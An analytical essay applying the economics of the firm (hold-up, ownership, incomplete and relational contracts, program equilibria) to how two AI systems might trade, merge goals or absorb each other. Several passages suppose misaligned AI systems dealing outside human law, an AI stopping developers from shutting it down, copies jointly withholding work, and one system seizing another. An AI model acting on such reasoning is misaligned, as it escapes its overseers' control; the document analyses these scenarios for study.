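Coase already doubted that asset specificity was an important reason for integration. He had considered the idea in 1932, but businessmen told him that contracts could handle the risk. A customer could, for example, buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's factory. His preferred counterexample was A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee with equipment largely specific to its main customer, General Motors. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. Klein replied that frames offered greater economies of scale than bodies and apparently required less specific investment, so integration would have cost more and brought less benefit.

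Klein has since changed his account. He now accepts that the new plants were beside General Motors' plants and that General Motors owned the specialised dies. He places the hold-up in 1922, when General Motors asked for smaller body plants next to its assembly plants, which the contract had not provided for. Fisher resisted and agreed only when General Motors provided half of the additional capital, while the price formula stayed the same. For illustration, suppose a plant costs 100 and produces bodies at a cost of 100 a year. The annual margin is 17.6, which is 17.6 per cent of Fisher's investment if it pays for the whole plant and 35.2 per cent if it pays for half.

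In Klein's account, Fisher threatened to build plants in the wrong places but never had to. He argues that if two well-informed parties can renegotiate easily, they will avoid the waste and change only how they share the profit. That is plausible, but it makes his claim much harder to test, because a successful hold-up and an ordinary negotiation would produce the same efficient plants. Klein does see some waste in 1925 and 1926, when a dispute over a new plant in Flint left Fisher shipping Buick bodies from Detroit.

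The payment for the plants may have been a remedy for hold-up as easily as a result of it. Coase says that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their use, and in the hold-up game, A could make a similar payment in advance to persuade B to invest at all. Klein thinks Fisher needed no such protection, because General Motors had promised to buy its bodies from Fisher until 1929. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, replies that Fisher had other things to lose. Small plants far from Detroit would have served its other customers badly, and it would have faced stronger competitors when the contract ended. Brooks had been Coase's research assistant on the case, but the point is reasonable.

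The published accounts do not settle the matter because they do not establish whether General Motors paid more than the move would have cost Fisher. They also differ on the price of the final purchase. In 1988 Klein described the terms as highly favourable to Fisher and treated them as part of the hold-up, but by 2009 he wrote that they gave Fisher no continuing return from the hold-up. Brooks quotes Coase's eventual conclusion that the argument over Flint had been "a normal business dispute".

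The best-documented hold-up came after General Motors bought Fisher Body. *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (Freeland, 2000) attributes the purchase mainly to General Motors' fear that the Fisher brothers would leave and to the problem of financing new plants. The purchase did let General Motors decide where the plants would go. Within weeks, it announced the Flint plant that Fisher had resisted.

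Owning Fisher Body did not secure the Fisher brothers' knowledge for General Motors. The brothers lost their fortunes in the Depression, and in 1934 they threatened to leave together unless they received options on General Motors shares. They first asked for options on 200,000 shares at $40 each and settled for 100,000. Senior executives of General Motors and its largest shareholder, Du Pont, supplied these from their own holdings. A letter from the time describes the demand as "almost a 'hold up'". The threat was credible because the brothers had kept the body business separate, and few others at General Motors understood it.

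Klein had argued in 1988 that this would not happen, because knowledge of how to make bodies belonged to a large team and the brothers could not persuade everyone to walk out at once. His argument is even weaker for AI systems. If A takes control of B and runs a thousand copies of it, the copies share a goal and may find it easy to stop work together. A could keep an archived copy as insurance, but that copy would have the same goal and might make the same demand once A started it. A would be safer if it learned B's methods or trained a replacement that did not share B's goal. General Motors did something similar after 1934, when it took over management of the body business to end the brothers' monopoly on knowledge.

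### The statistical record

A disputed case cannot show how often specificity leads to integration, so economists have compared large numbers of transactions. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, examined 133 components used by Ford and General Motors. They measured specificity by the engineering effort spent developing each component, reasoning that the developer gains know-how that the carmaker cannot easily transfer to another supplier. The carmakers were more likely to make a component themselves when it had required more engineering effort.

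Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied nearly 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. Some power stations stand beside a mine, which is a clear case of site specificity. A large annual delivery is a kind of dedicated asset, because a mine that loses such a customer may struggle to replace it. Contracts were longer in both situations, and also for coal from the western states, where a utility usually had fewer good alternatives if a supplier let it down.

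Together, these two studies suggest that specificity makes firms seek protection, though not always by integrating. The carmakers produced components themselves, whereas the utilities in Joskow's sample signed long-term contracts, as Coase would have expected. This report classes those contracts as hybrids.

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviewed research across many industries and found broad support for the prediction that firms integrate more when assets are more specific. The economist Michael Whinston had already called this evidence "one of the great success stories in industrial organization", and Klein quotes him with approval. The case for asset specificity therefore does not depend on what happened at Fisher Body.

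These studies are limited because they compare arrangements that firms actually made, so they miss investments that never happened. Coase observed that opportunism is rarely a problem in practice, but Klein replies that firms avoid relationships in which they expect trouble, and nobody sees the factories they decided not to build. In the hold-up game, if B refused, there would be no contract or program for a researcher to count. Another limit is that firms choose how specific to make their assets. A carmaker that plans to produce a component itself can safely give it an unusual design, so the design may be a result of integration rather than its cause.

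For AI systems, the evidence supports the direction of Williamson's prediction but does not show how hard it must be to replace a partner before trade fails. The firms in these studies had courts and slow-moving assets, and the existing data contain no goal mergers. Engineering effort would also be a poor measure of specificity where a machine can redo a year's engineering in an afternoon. A better test would record how long an AI system takes to replace a partner and how much performance it loses in the meantime, then compare both with the arrangements it makes.

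## Incomplete contracts and who keeps control

If A and B had an enforced contract that covered every possible event, neither could hold the other up. Before writing its specialised program, B would know what A would owe it in any circumstances. Real contracts have gaps, so somebody has to decide what happens when an event isn't covered. Since the 1980s, some economists have explained ownership as the right to make those decisions. Their theory predicts which of two systems should control an asset that both need, and it helps show what a goal merger could achieve that control alone could not.

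### Why contracts have gaps

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody knows at the start which of the many possible impurities will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can offer to pay for cleaner coal, but it has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can charge a great deal.

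Unlike the plant and the mine, parties may foresee an event but be unable to prove that it happened. Moore and Hart (1988) point out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that parties often cannot describe circumstances precisely enough for an outsider, such as a court, to verify later which ones occurred. Suppose A promises to compensate B for any slowdown that is A's fault. Both may know that A slowed its machines on purpose, but a third system would see only that they were slow.

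Drafting also takes effort, and a clause about an unlikely event may not be worth it. According to *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of the field, parties often choose a simple contract and expect to renegotiate once they know more.

More capable AI systems would reduce drafting costs the most. They could write and check thousands of clauses in minutes, but they could not deal with every case separately, since twenty events that may or may not happen can combine in more than a million ways. They would need general rules, which sometimes give bad results in cases that nobody considered. Better foresight would be of limited help. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter on the economics of very powerful AI, argues that contracts will stay incomplete even among machines, partly because the machines themselves will increase the number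 of events that a contract has to cover.

It is harder to predict whether AI systems could prove more to outsiders. A could give an auditor far more detailed records than any human firm keeps, but the auditor would have to trust that A had not altered them, and A and B may not know any outsider they both trust. The remaining gaps in contracts between capable systems would therefore often concern facts that both systems know but cannot prove to an outsider.

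### Residual control rights

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished two kinds of rights over an asset. Specific rights are those a contract lists, such as the right to a thousand tonnes of coal a week. *Residual control rights* are the rights to decide how the asset is used in situations the contract doesn't cover. They defined ownership as holding these residual rights.

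Hart recalls that he and Sanford Grossman came to see the difference between a firm and a contract as a matter of who decides about the things a contract leaves out. They had first looked for the difference in authority, as Coase had done, but a customer who can order any quantity at agreed prices also has a kind of authority over the supplier, and nobody would call the supplier an employee. If the power plant buys the mine, it makes the decisions a contract would leave out, so it can order the manager to dig cleaner coal and replace her if she refuses. That makes it safe for the plant to settle next to the mine and install a boiler designed for that mine's coal.

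But the purchase also gives the mine's manager less reason to look for savings. While she owned the mine, she could carry out an idea for running it more cheaply and keep the benefit. As an employee, she needs the owner's permission, and the owner can demand part of the gain in return. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, one firm buys another when control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than the loss of control lowers the productivity of the seller's.

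Williamson emphasised the cost of haggling after circumstances change. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides can then see what the contract left out and reach an efficient deal, so the only inefficiency is in the investments made beforehand. If A and B became perfect negotiators, Williamson's reason for integrating would be weaker, but Grossman and Hart's would be as strong as before, because they already assume perfect negotiation.

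*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership more narrowly, as the ability to exclude others from an asset. The owner of a machine decides who may work on it. This also gives the owner some control over workers who need the machine, because they have a reason to please the owner. An employer can also dismiss one worker and keep everything else, whereas a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole supplier. The definition suits A and B well because it doesn't depend on legal title, so A owns a computer in this sense if it can lock B out.

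### Two investments in one cluster

Suppose A and B both want to use a new cluster of machines, and only one of them can own it. A can spend 30 units learning to run the cluster efficiently. This adds 50 to what they produce together, or 40 if A owns the cluster and works without B. B can spend 20 learning to write software for the cluster, which adds 36 to their joint output, or 30 if B owns the cluster and works without A. A system that doesn't own the cluster gets nothing from its investment if it works alone, because the owner can lock it out.

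No contract can specify these investments, because an outsider could not tell how much either system had learned. The two systems therefore invest first and bargain afterwards, with the same even split as in the hold-up game. Each investor receives the average of what its investment adds when the two work together and what it adds when the investor works alone.

When A owns the cluster, A receives ½(50 + 40) = 45 for an investment that costs 30, so it invests. B receives ½(36 + 0) = 18 for one that costs 20, so it does not.

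| Arrangement | A's return (cost 30) | B's return (cost 20) | Who invests | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A owns the cluster | 45 | 18 | A | 20 |
| B owns the cluster | 25 | 33 | B | 16 |
| Each can veto its use | 25 | 18 | Neither | 0 |
| Goal merger | – | – | C makes both investments | 36, less the cost of merging |

A should own the cluster, and if B owns it at the start, A can buy it. A makes a profit of 3 if B owns the cluster and 15 if A does, so A would pay up to 12 for it. B makes 13 if it owns the cluster and 5 if A does, so B would accept anything above 8. Any price between 8 and 12 leaves both better off.

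Shared control does worst in this example because neither system can use the cluster without the other's consent. Hart and Moore reach a similar conclusion about assets that are useless without each other, such as the galley and the hull of a yacht. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, either could stop the other from using the yacht, so one person should own both.

Their yacht example also shows what happens when a third party owns the asset. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer in the area. If a skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef 80, which is less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can easily hire a different skipper. The chef then receives half, or 120,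 and makes the investment. An owner who contributes nothing special still takes a share, which discourages those who do contribute. AI systems that worked on hardware owned by another system would have the same problem.

### How a goal merger differs from ownership

A's ownership of the cluster is a limited form of common control. A decides whether B may use the machines, but B still has its own goal, and the two still bargain over what B's skill is worth. B expects to lose half the value of that skill in the bargaining, so it does not invest. No ownership arrangement in the table solves this problem, because giving B more protection means giving A less.

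After a goal merger, C makes both investments and has nobody to bargain with. It spends 50 and produces 86, for a net gain of 36. The merger beats A's ownership only if designing, negotiating and checking C costs less than 16. This advantage is separate from the savings on supervision that Dai described, and would exist even if supervision cost nothing.

The advantage is sensitive to the numbers. If learning to use the cluster cost B 17 instead of 20, B would invest even with A as the owner, because it would receive 18. A and B would then make both investments while keeping separate goals, and this reason for merging would disappear. This may often be the case for a capable system that learns with little effort.

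The theory was also designed for people, whom nobody can own. Hart notes that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, since she could demand a huge raise. But B's neural network is a set of files, and A might gain control of them along with the cluster. If A could then train the skill into B directly, B's expected return on learning it would no longer matter. A could obtain the full 36, minus the cost of training B and making it use the skill, without a goal merger. B would have little reason to agree to this in advance, so this much control is more likely to follow absorption than a voluntary sale.

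### Gaps in a goal

Developers face a similar problem when they train an AI system, because a reward, like a contract, cannot cover everything. Hadfield and Koh draw on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) for this comparison.

The comparison is less exact for residual control. In a business, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract omits. A trained AI system acts on whatever it has learned, and its developers can change the result only if they notice the problem and can still stop or retrain the system. Hadfield and Koh leave open how AI agents should fill such gaps and when they should defer to people. If A can prevent its developers from shutting it down, it has taken the residual control rights in Hart and Moore's sense, regardless of who legally owns the data centre.

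If A and B built C, they would become its designers. If both had explicit utility functions, they could copy these into C and would only have to settle the weights and units. But if A's goal existed only as a set of tendencies in a neural network, A would have to describe it, and the description might have gaps. The parties to an ordinary contract can renegotiate when they find a gap. After a complete merger, neither A nor B would be left to renegotiate, and C would follow the goal as written. A and B would therefore have to find the gaps before merging, and the cost of doing so counts towards the limit of 16.

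### When an owner can copy what a worker knows

In the cluster example, B's skill gives it some bargaining power even when A is the owner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine what happens when AI lets an owner acquire knowledge like B's. They start from Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the knowledge it would need and cannot pass it on.

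The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the central office of a café chain and the managers of its two cafés. Neither a café nor knowledge of its neighbourhood is worth anything without the other. If the managers cannot pass on their knowledge, they should own the cafés. A manager who owns her café can still use it if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn about the neighbourhood. Headquarters loses nothing by this, because it couldn't use the café without what she knows.

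AI can *codify* such knowledge, which means putting it into a form that others can store and copy, such as a database or the weights of a neural network. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which directing the cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is her return when she works alone in her own café divided by her return when she also has headquarters' help. If she would get half as much alone, α is 0.5 and λ must exceed 2.5 to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may still be better when it isn't met.

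They also allow for a headquarters that can keep track of only K of its N local businesses. The condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.3, λ must exceed about 2.7 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only about 1.4 if it can handle all ten. AI that processes more information therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

Codifying knowledge removes Hayek's obstacle to central ownership, but it favours central ownership only if the gains from coordination are large enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that codification can instead favour decentralised ownership if headquarters' own knowledge becomes easy to transfer to the managers. On balance, they expect considerably more centralisation.

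Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence from human firms. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. The cookie shops illustrate the mechanism well. The retail figures also fit the theory, but large chains may have grown for many other reasons, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

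Two features of the model limit what it implies about A and B. It does not allow the two managers to work together without headquarters, whereas A and B have no headquarters and would deal with each other directly. It also treats codification as a result of technology, but B could choose how to store what it learns. If B expected A to copy its notes and stop paying, it would expect a return of 0 on its skill instead of 18, so it might keep no notes, encrypt them or learn nothing. Inside C, nobody would have a reason to hide knowledge, so a goal merger may benefit more from easy copying than common control does.

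Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider an economy run entirely by AI. Some decisions would remain local because communication takes time. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to act on its own. They suggest that distributed AI agents may need residual control rights to deal with events nobody foresaw. But local decisions do not require separate goals. C could send a copy of itself to Mars with full authority, as long as the copy kept C's goal.

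### Could a cleverer contract replace ownership?

The ownership example assumes an even split, but a contract might change that. Suppose A owns the cluster and the two agree in advance that B will make one final offer, which A can only accept or refuse. B will offer A just over 40, which is what A could earn alone. A still invests, because 40 is more than the 30 it spends. B keeps the full 36 that its skill adds, so it invests too. The net gain is 36, the same as from a goal merger that costs nothing. A's profit falls from 15 to 10 and B's rises from 5 to 26, so B could compensate A beforehand and both would be better off.

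Hart describes a similar combination, in which one party owns the asset and the contract gives the other the bargaining power. He says he knows of few contracts that allocate bargaining power this way. The contract also has to stop the owner from making a counteroffer or waiting for a better offer.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, made a more general objection. The standard theory assumes that the parties can predict how each investment will affect their future payoffs, even though they cannot describe the events that will produce them. Maskin and Tirole argue that such parties could write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. For example, A and B might not know which program A will need next year, but they could agree on how the price will depend on its value to A and its cost to B. Tirole (1999) describes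 the underlying difficulty as a tension between assuming rational parties and assuming transaction costs.

The parties still have to report values and costs honestly when no outsider can check them. Hart explains a procedure that Maskin and Tirole proposed for getting honest reports. Suppose B's true cost of supplying a program is 20, which A knows but cannot prove. The contract pays B 50 plus half of whatever cost it announces. If B is honest, it receives 60 and keeps 40 after its costs. If it can reduce its cost to 10, it keeps 45, so the contract rewards it for becoming more efficient without giving it ownership of anything. But if its cost is still 20, B could also gain 5 by falsely announcing a cost of 30.

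To prevent this, the contract allows A to challenge B's announcement and name a lower cost, in this case 20. B pays a large fine to a third party, then chooses whether to supply the program at 25, halfway between the two figures. B would refuse if its cost were really 30, but its cost is 20, so it accepts. This reveals the lie, and A receives the fine. If A makes a false challenge, B refuses to supply and A pays a fine too. Rational parties foresee this, so B tells the truth and A never needs to challenge it.

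Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. As Hart summarises the result, ownership matters again if the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use a third party, and can always renegotiate. Renegotiation matters because these procedures rely on the threat of an outcome that is bad for A and B jointly, such as a fine paid to an outsider. The threat is not credible if A and B can agree to avoid that outcome when the time comes.

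Segal (1999) reached a related result for cases where only one of many possible trades will turn out to be worthwhile and the parties cannot prevent renegotiation. As the number of possible trades grows, even an elaborate long-term contract ends up achieving no more than waiting to agree on the trade. Maskin and Tirole, however, show that their objection survives renegotiation in the usual models if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) made clear that he disputed the theory's foundations, not its insights about ownership.

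Hart himself is uncomfortable with the assumptions needed to defend the theory. He knows of no real contract that uses a procedure like Maskin and Tirole's, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. That defence may not apply to AI systems, which might follow such a procedure without difficulty. If so, ownership would matter less to them than it does to firms, and they could more often stay separate and rely on contracts.

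Other features of AI systems could favour Hart and Moore's reply. If A values every extra unit in its trading account equally, it is indifferent to risk. It may also have no third party to hold a fine. Whether the procedure works would then depend largely on whether A and B could bind themselves not to renegotiate. The procedure also requires each to be sure how the other will reason, and Hart cites work showing that it can fail if the parties are even slightly unsure what the other knows.

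A little evidence suggests that AI systems can benefit from contracts. In an experiment cited by Hadfield and Koh, Haupt and colleagues (2022) let reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error, write formal contracts with each other, and the learners cooperated better as a result. The experiment is older than current AI agents, and contracts are easy to use in a simulation because its designers can define a breach exactly and make payments automatic.

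Hadfield and Koh write that people often rely on shared norms to fill the gaps in real contracts, and they ask how to build AI agents that could do the same. They also note that informal agreements between people usually depend on money, while developers typically train AI agents for narrow goals and have given them no equivalent of money. A and B could still make an informal agreement, because A can offer B machine time for its experiments.

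## Keeping bargains where no court will enforce them

A and B might have nobody to enforce even an excellent contract. The theory of the firm assumes courts and property law. In Hart's example, a power plant gains control of a coal mine by buying it, but only because the law recognises the sale. Misaligned systems acting against human wishes could not rely on courts or property law. If A supplied too few machine hours, B would be unlikely to sue, because it would have to tell the court what it wanted the machines for.

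Smugglers and cartels also trade without courts, and their methods might work for AI systems. Some give each side another reason to keep its promises, and one makes promises almost unnecessary.

### Immediate exchange

If A and B exchange goods at the same moment, and each can check what it receives on the spot, neither has to trust the other. But if A trades machine time for B's program, the machine time takes weeks to deliver, while A can copy the program in seconds. A may also take months to discover that the program fails under heavy load.

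They can reduce the risk by dividing the exchange into instalments. B delivers one module, A supplies a day of machine time, and so on, so a cheat gains only one instalment. But some goods don't divide well. If the first nine modules are useless without the tenth, A will have supplied nine days of machine time and received nothing it can use, and B can demand much more machine time for the last module.

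### Relational contracts

A *relational contract* is an informal agreement that each side keeps because it values future dealings. Cartels depend on relational contracts because no court will enforce an agreement to fix prices. Members keep to the agreement only while they expect to earn more from staying in the cartel than from undercutting it once.

Suppose B can gain 40 by cheating A. A then refuses to deal with B again, which costs B 10 in every later period. Write δ for B's discount factor, the value to B today of one unit it will receive next period. The loss is worth

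10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ ÷ (1 − δ)

B keeps the agreement if this is at least 40, which means

δ ≥ 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.8

If δ is 0.9, B would lose 90 in business by cheating, so it stays honest. If δ is 0.7, B would lose only about 23, so it cheats.

This assumes that A and B would otherwise deal with each other forever. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance in each period that their dealings end, perhaps because a developer shuts one of them down. B must then multiply δ by 0.75. Even if B cared about the future as much as the present, its effective discount factor would be 0.75, which is below 0.8. It would expect to lose only 30 by cheating, so it would cheat. A perfectly patient system would keep the bargain only if the chance of an ending in each period were at most 20 per cent. For a system with a δ of 0.95, the limit is about 16 per cent.

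Misaligned systems could easily face risks that high, since developers often retrain and replace their models. A known final date would be even worse. B would cheat in the last period, and A, foreseeing this, would have no reason to be honest in the period before. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier period, so the agreement would fail from the start.

Instalments help here too. Suppose the periods are months, and A and B switch to daily deals, each a thirtieth of the size. The gain from cheating and the loss per period shrink in the same proportion, so the threshold remains 0.8. But a 25 per cent chance of an ending each month is less than 1 per cent each day, which is easily low enough for a patient B to keep cooperating. This works only if A discovers a bad delivery within a day. If that takes a month, B can cheat thirty times first and gain 40, as it could with monthly deals.

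A also has to decide when to treat a bad program as cheating. If A stops dealing with B after one bad program, an honest mistake can end the relationship, but if A always forgives, B can cheat and call it a mistake.

### Hostages and reputation

When future business is worth too little to keep B honest, B can offer a hostage, which is something it will lose if it cheats. Medieval rulers sometimes sent their sons to live at another ruler's court for this purpose. With the 25 per cent chance that dealings end, a perfectly patient B gains 40 by cheating and loses 30 in future business, so a hostage worth 10 to B is just enough.

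A good hostage is something the giver values but the holder has almost no use for. If B deposited machine-time credits with A, A could invent a breach and keep them. B's archive of experimental results would be better, because A has no use for it. But B could secretly keep a copy, and then it would lose nothing by cheating. Software therefore makes a poor hostage. Hardware is harder to duplicate, but B has hardly any, and A's machines would be about as useful to B as they are to A.

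Investments in the relationship can also serve as hostages. Suppose B has written a program that is worth little to anyone but A, and A has bought chips that run only B's programs well. Each would lose a lot if they stopped trading, which can make each more careful not to provoke the other. By contrast, asset specificity on only one side invites hold-up.

A reputation for cheating can also lose B business with other partners. If two more systems hear that B cheated and stop dealing with it, and B loses 10 per period from each, its total loss is 30 per period and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. Even with a 25 per cent chance each period that all these dealings end, B will stay honest if δ is at least 0.76. But the other systems have to know that B was the one that cheated, and they have to believe A, which might be lying to damage a competitor.

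A commenter on *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* doubts that anyone could identify and punish an AI that cheats. People can't easily hide from a government or stay anonymous because they have bodies, but a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to break an agreement and disappear easily. The commenter adds that AI systems may vary much more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make them less predictable to each other.

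This objection applies more to B than to A. A's data centre can't disappear, and a copy of A without it would have little to sell. B could return under a new name, but it would give up the good reputation of its old one. If other systems gave every stranger terms worse by 10 for the first four periods, a patient B would lose everything it had gained by cheating. Honest newcomers would get the same terms, so they would gain less from trade too.

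### A trusted third party

A third system, D, could hold A's payment and B's program, test the program, and then release both. D can settle only disputes about things it can check.

They also have to trust D not to take a bribe. B gains 40 by cheating, so it could offer D up to 40 to approve a bad program. Suppose D earns 1 from each of 50 exchanges per period and would lose all this business if anyone found out. D will refuse the bribe if its own discount factor is at least 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44. An intermediary with many customers is therefore easier to trust than one with few, provided the customers would hear about the bribe.

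D can hold deposits without being powerful. But if D has to punish A by force, it must be stronger than A, and then it could take what A owns.

A and B could build a simple arbiter together instead of finding a third party. Its only goal would be to apply their contract, and both could inspect each part as they added it. If they could verify C, they could probably verify the arbiter too, and might then be able to keep trading without merging.

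### Reading a partner's code

Unlike human traders, who cannot read each other's minds, AI systems might be able to read each other's code. Suppose two systems, A and B, will deal only once. If both keep the bargain, each gains 10. If only one cheats, it gains 50 and the other loses 45. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat, even though each would be better off if both kept the bargain. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

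Hadfield and Koh describe Tennenholtz's (2004) proposed solution, called a *program equilibrium*. Each side submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. Suppose both submit a program that keeps the bargain if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The two programs match, so both keep the bargain and each side gains 10. If B submitted anything else, A's program would cheat and B would gain nothing at best. Neither side can do better by switching programs, even though they will never meet again.

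Comparing text is a very strict test, since one extra space would end the cooperation. Hadfield and Koh also cite work on agents that act on predictions of each other's choices. For example, each program could simulate the other and copy its choice. Two such programs might simulate each other forever, but the chain of simulations eventually ends if each has a small probability, ε, of keeping the bargain without simulating the other. Against such a program, a system that always cheats gains 50ε on average, so keeping the bargain gains at least as much as long as ε is no more than 0.2.

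The programs in these models are short, and a neural network is much harder to read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a forum post, compares AIs coordinating by reading each other's networks to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. It argues that this would require much better interpretability, meaning methods for working out what a network does from its internal numbers. The post also doubts that AI systems will have explicit utility functions to merge.

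Dai had already responded to a similar doubt in the comments on his post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He suggested that two systems might be able to merge without writing their goals down. They could find the parts of their networks that encode the goals and build a successor that optimises a weighted average of their outputs. If most systems could not do this, those with cleanly separable goals might outcompete them by merging. That is possible, but it assumes that a system with separable goals can be nearly as capable as one without.

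Showing code is also risky. Another commenter noted that a system is easy to deceive if it believes whatever code it sees, and may be easy to exploit if it always shows its real code. B's code is its main asset. If A could inspect all of it, A could copy the useful parts, or run B repeatedly to find the lowest price it would accept. They could run the inspection on a sealed machine that reports only whether B will keep the bargain, but then both would have to trust whoever built the machine.

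B could also change its own goals so that it no longer wanted to cheat. Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent might adopt new preferences because doing so would better serve its current ones. B would gain from becoming honest if A agreed to deals it would otherwise refuse. But A would have to confirm that the change was real and that B would not reverse it later, which would again require inspection.

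### Whether bargaining or enforcement is harder

All these methods help A and B keep an agreement, but A and B have to reach one first. In the comments on Dai's post, one reader argued that deciding how to share the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation and would be one for AI systems too. The reader's examples were children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war.

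Dai thought that enforcement was usually a bigger problem than bargaining. Large companies suffer from shirking, political infighting and red tape because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics often concentrate on publishing papers instead of on the most important problems, and Dai thought this was mainly because an agreement to reward publications is easy to enforce, while one to reward important work is not. Better bargaining would not help in either case. He added that AI systems with access to their own utility functions might also find bargaining easier, because they could use formal rules for dividing the gains.

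The reader then suggested that war happens only when the two sides do not share the same knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they could agree to the likely result without fighting. A reply in the same thread gave a counterexample. Suppose both countries know that the stronger one has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save that money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with the stronger country winning on nine of the ten faces. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could attack anyway, so agreeing to the roll could raise the weaker country's overall chance of being conquered from 90 to 99 per cent.

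To see what each side would choose, suppose everything the two countries own is worth $20 trillion and the winner takes it all. Their expected results, in trillions of dollars, are:

| | Stronger country | Weaker country |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll that both must honour | 18 | 2 |
| War | 17 | 1 |
| Die roll that nobody enforces | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Both countries prefer the enforced roll to war, but without enforcement, the weaker country is better off fighting at once. In another settlement discussed in the thread, the weaker country surrenders in return for compensation. Without enforcement, this fails too, because the stronger country could take the compensation back afterwards.

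Some settlements need no enforcement. If the countries divided the property 18 to 2, each would have more than it could expect from a war, so neither would have a reason to start one. This works only if the division doesn't change their relative strength much. If the extra property raised the stronger country's chance of victory to 99 per cent, a war would be worth 18.8 to it, more than the 18 it already had, so it would attack.

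Disagreement about who would win can also cause a war. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on game theory, uses a formal version of Fearon's (1995) puzzle of why wars happen so often when they are so costly, and considers the case where one nation has only partial information about the other. In the example, if the weaker country believes that its chance of winning is 30 per cent instead of 10, it will demand at least 5, while the stronger country still wants at least 17, and there is only 20 to divide. AI systems might be better at estimating who would win, but each would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength. As one commenter pointed out, it is unclear whether the ability to detect deception grows faster with intelligence than the ability to deceive.

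Better bargainers may also not reach more agreements. Hadfield and Koh note that a negotiator often gets better terms if it is less eager for a deal, and that people could quite easily make their AI agents less eager. If both sides do this, the agents may reject deals that would have benefited everyone. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) describes a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk in its own right, and says that successfully aligning the systems would not be enough to address it.

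Dai's emphasis on enforcement seems right for A and B, because they can both gain from an imperfect division, but even a fair one is of little use if one of them can take everything back. In the same discussion, Hanson found it implausible that AI systems would be vastly better than people at coordination. Dai replied that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did and would favour those that coordinate well. Another commenter objected that, in evolution, organisms often do best by benefiting from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, so his argument depends on such a mechanism being available.

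### When the stronger system takes over

A will sometimes do better to seize what B has than to keep any bargain with it. Suppose trade with B is worth 10 to A in every period, starting now, and A's discount factor is 0.9. The relationship is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. If A attacks, it succeeds with probability p and gains assets worth S. The attack costs K whether it succeeds or not, and trade ends either way. A gains by attacking if

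pS − K > 100

With p at 0.9, S at 150 and K at 20, the attack is worth 115, so A will absorb B. At the same S and K, A needs a chance of success above 80 per cent, so being stronger than B is not enough.

B can try to change any of these numbers. It could improve its defences, which would lower p and raise K. It could arrange to erase its best software if A attacked. If that reduced S to 60, the attack would be worth only 34. B could also offer A an extra 1.5 per period, which would make trade worth 115 to A, as much as the attack. Other systems can also protect B. If two of A's other trading partners, each worth as much to A as B is, would stop trading with A after an attack, A would lose another 200.

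But other strong systems may prefer to share in the seizure. A commenter on Dai's post noted that the European powers fought each other constantly but still divided up much of the world among themselves. Native peoples would have been wrong to expect the treaties between those powers to protect them.

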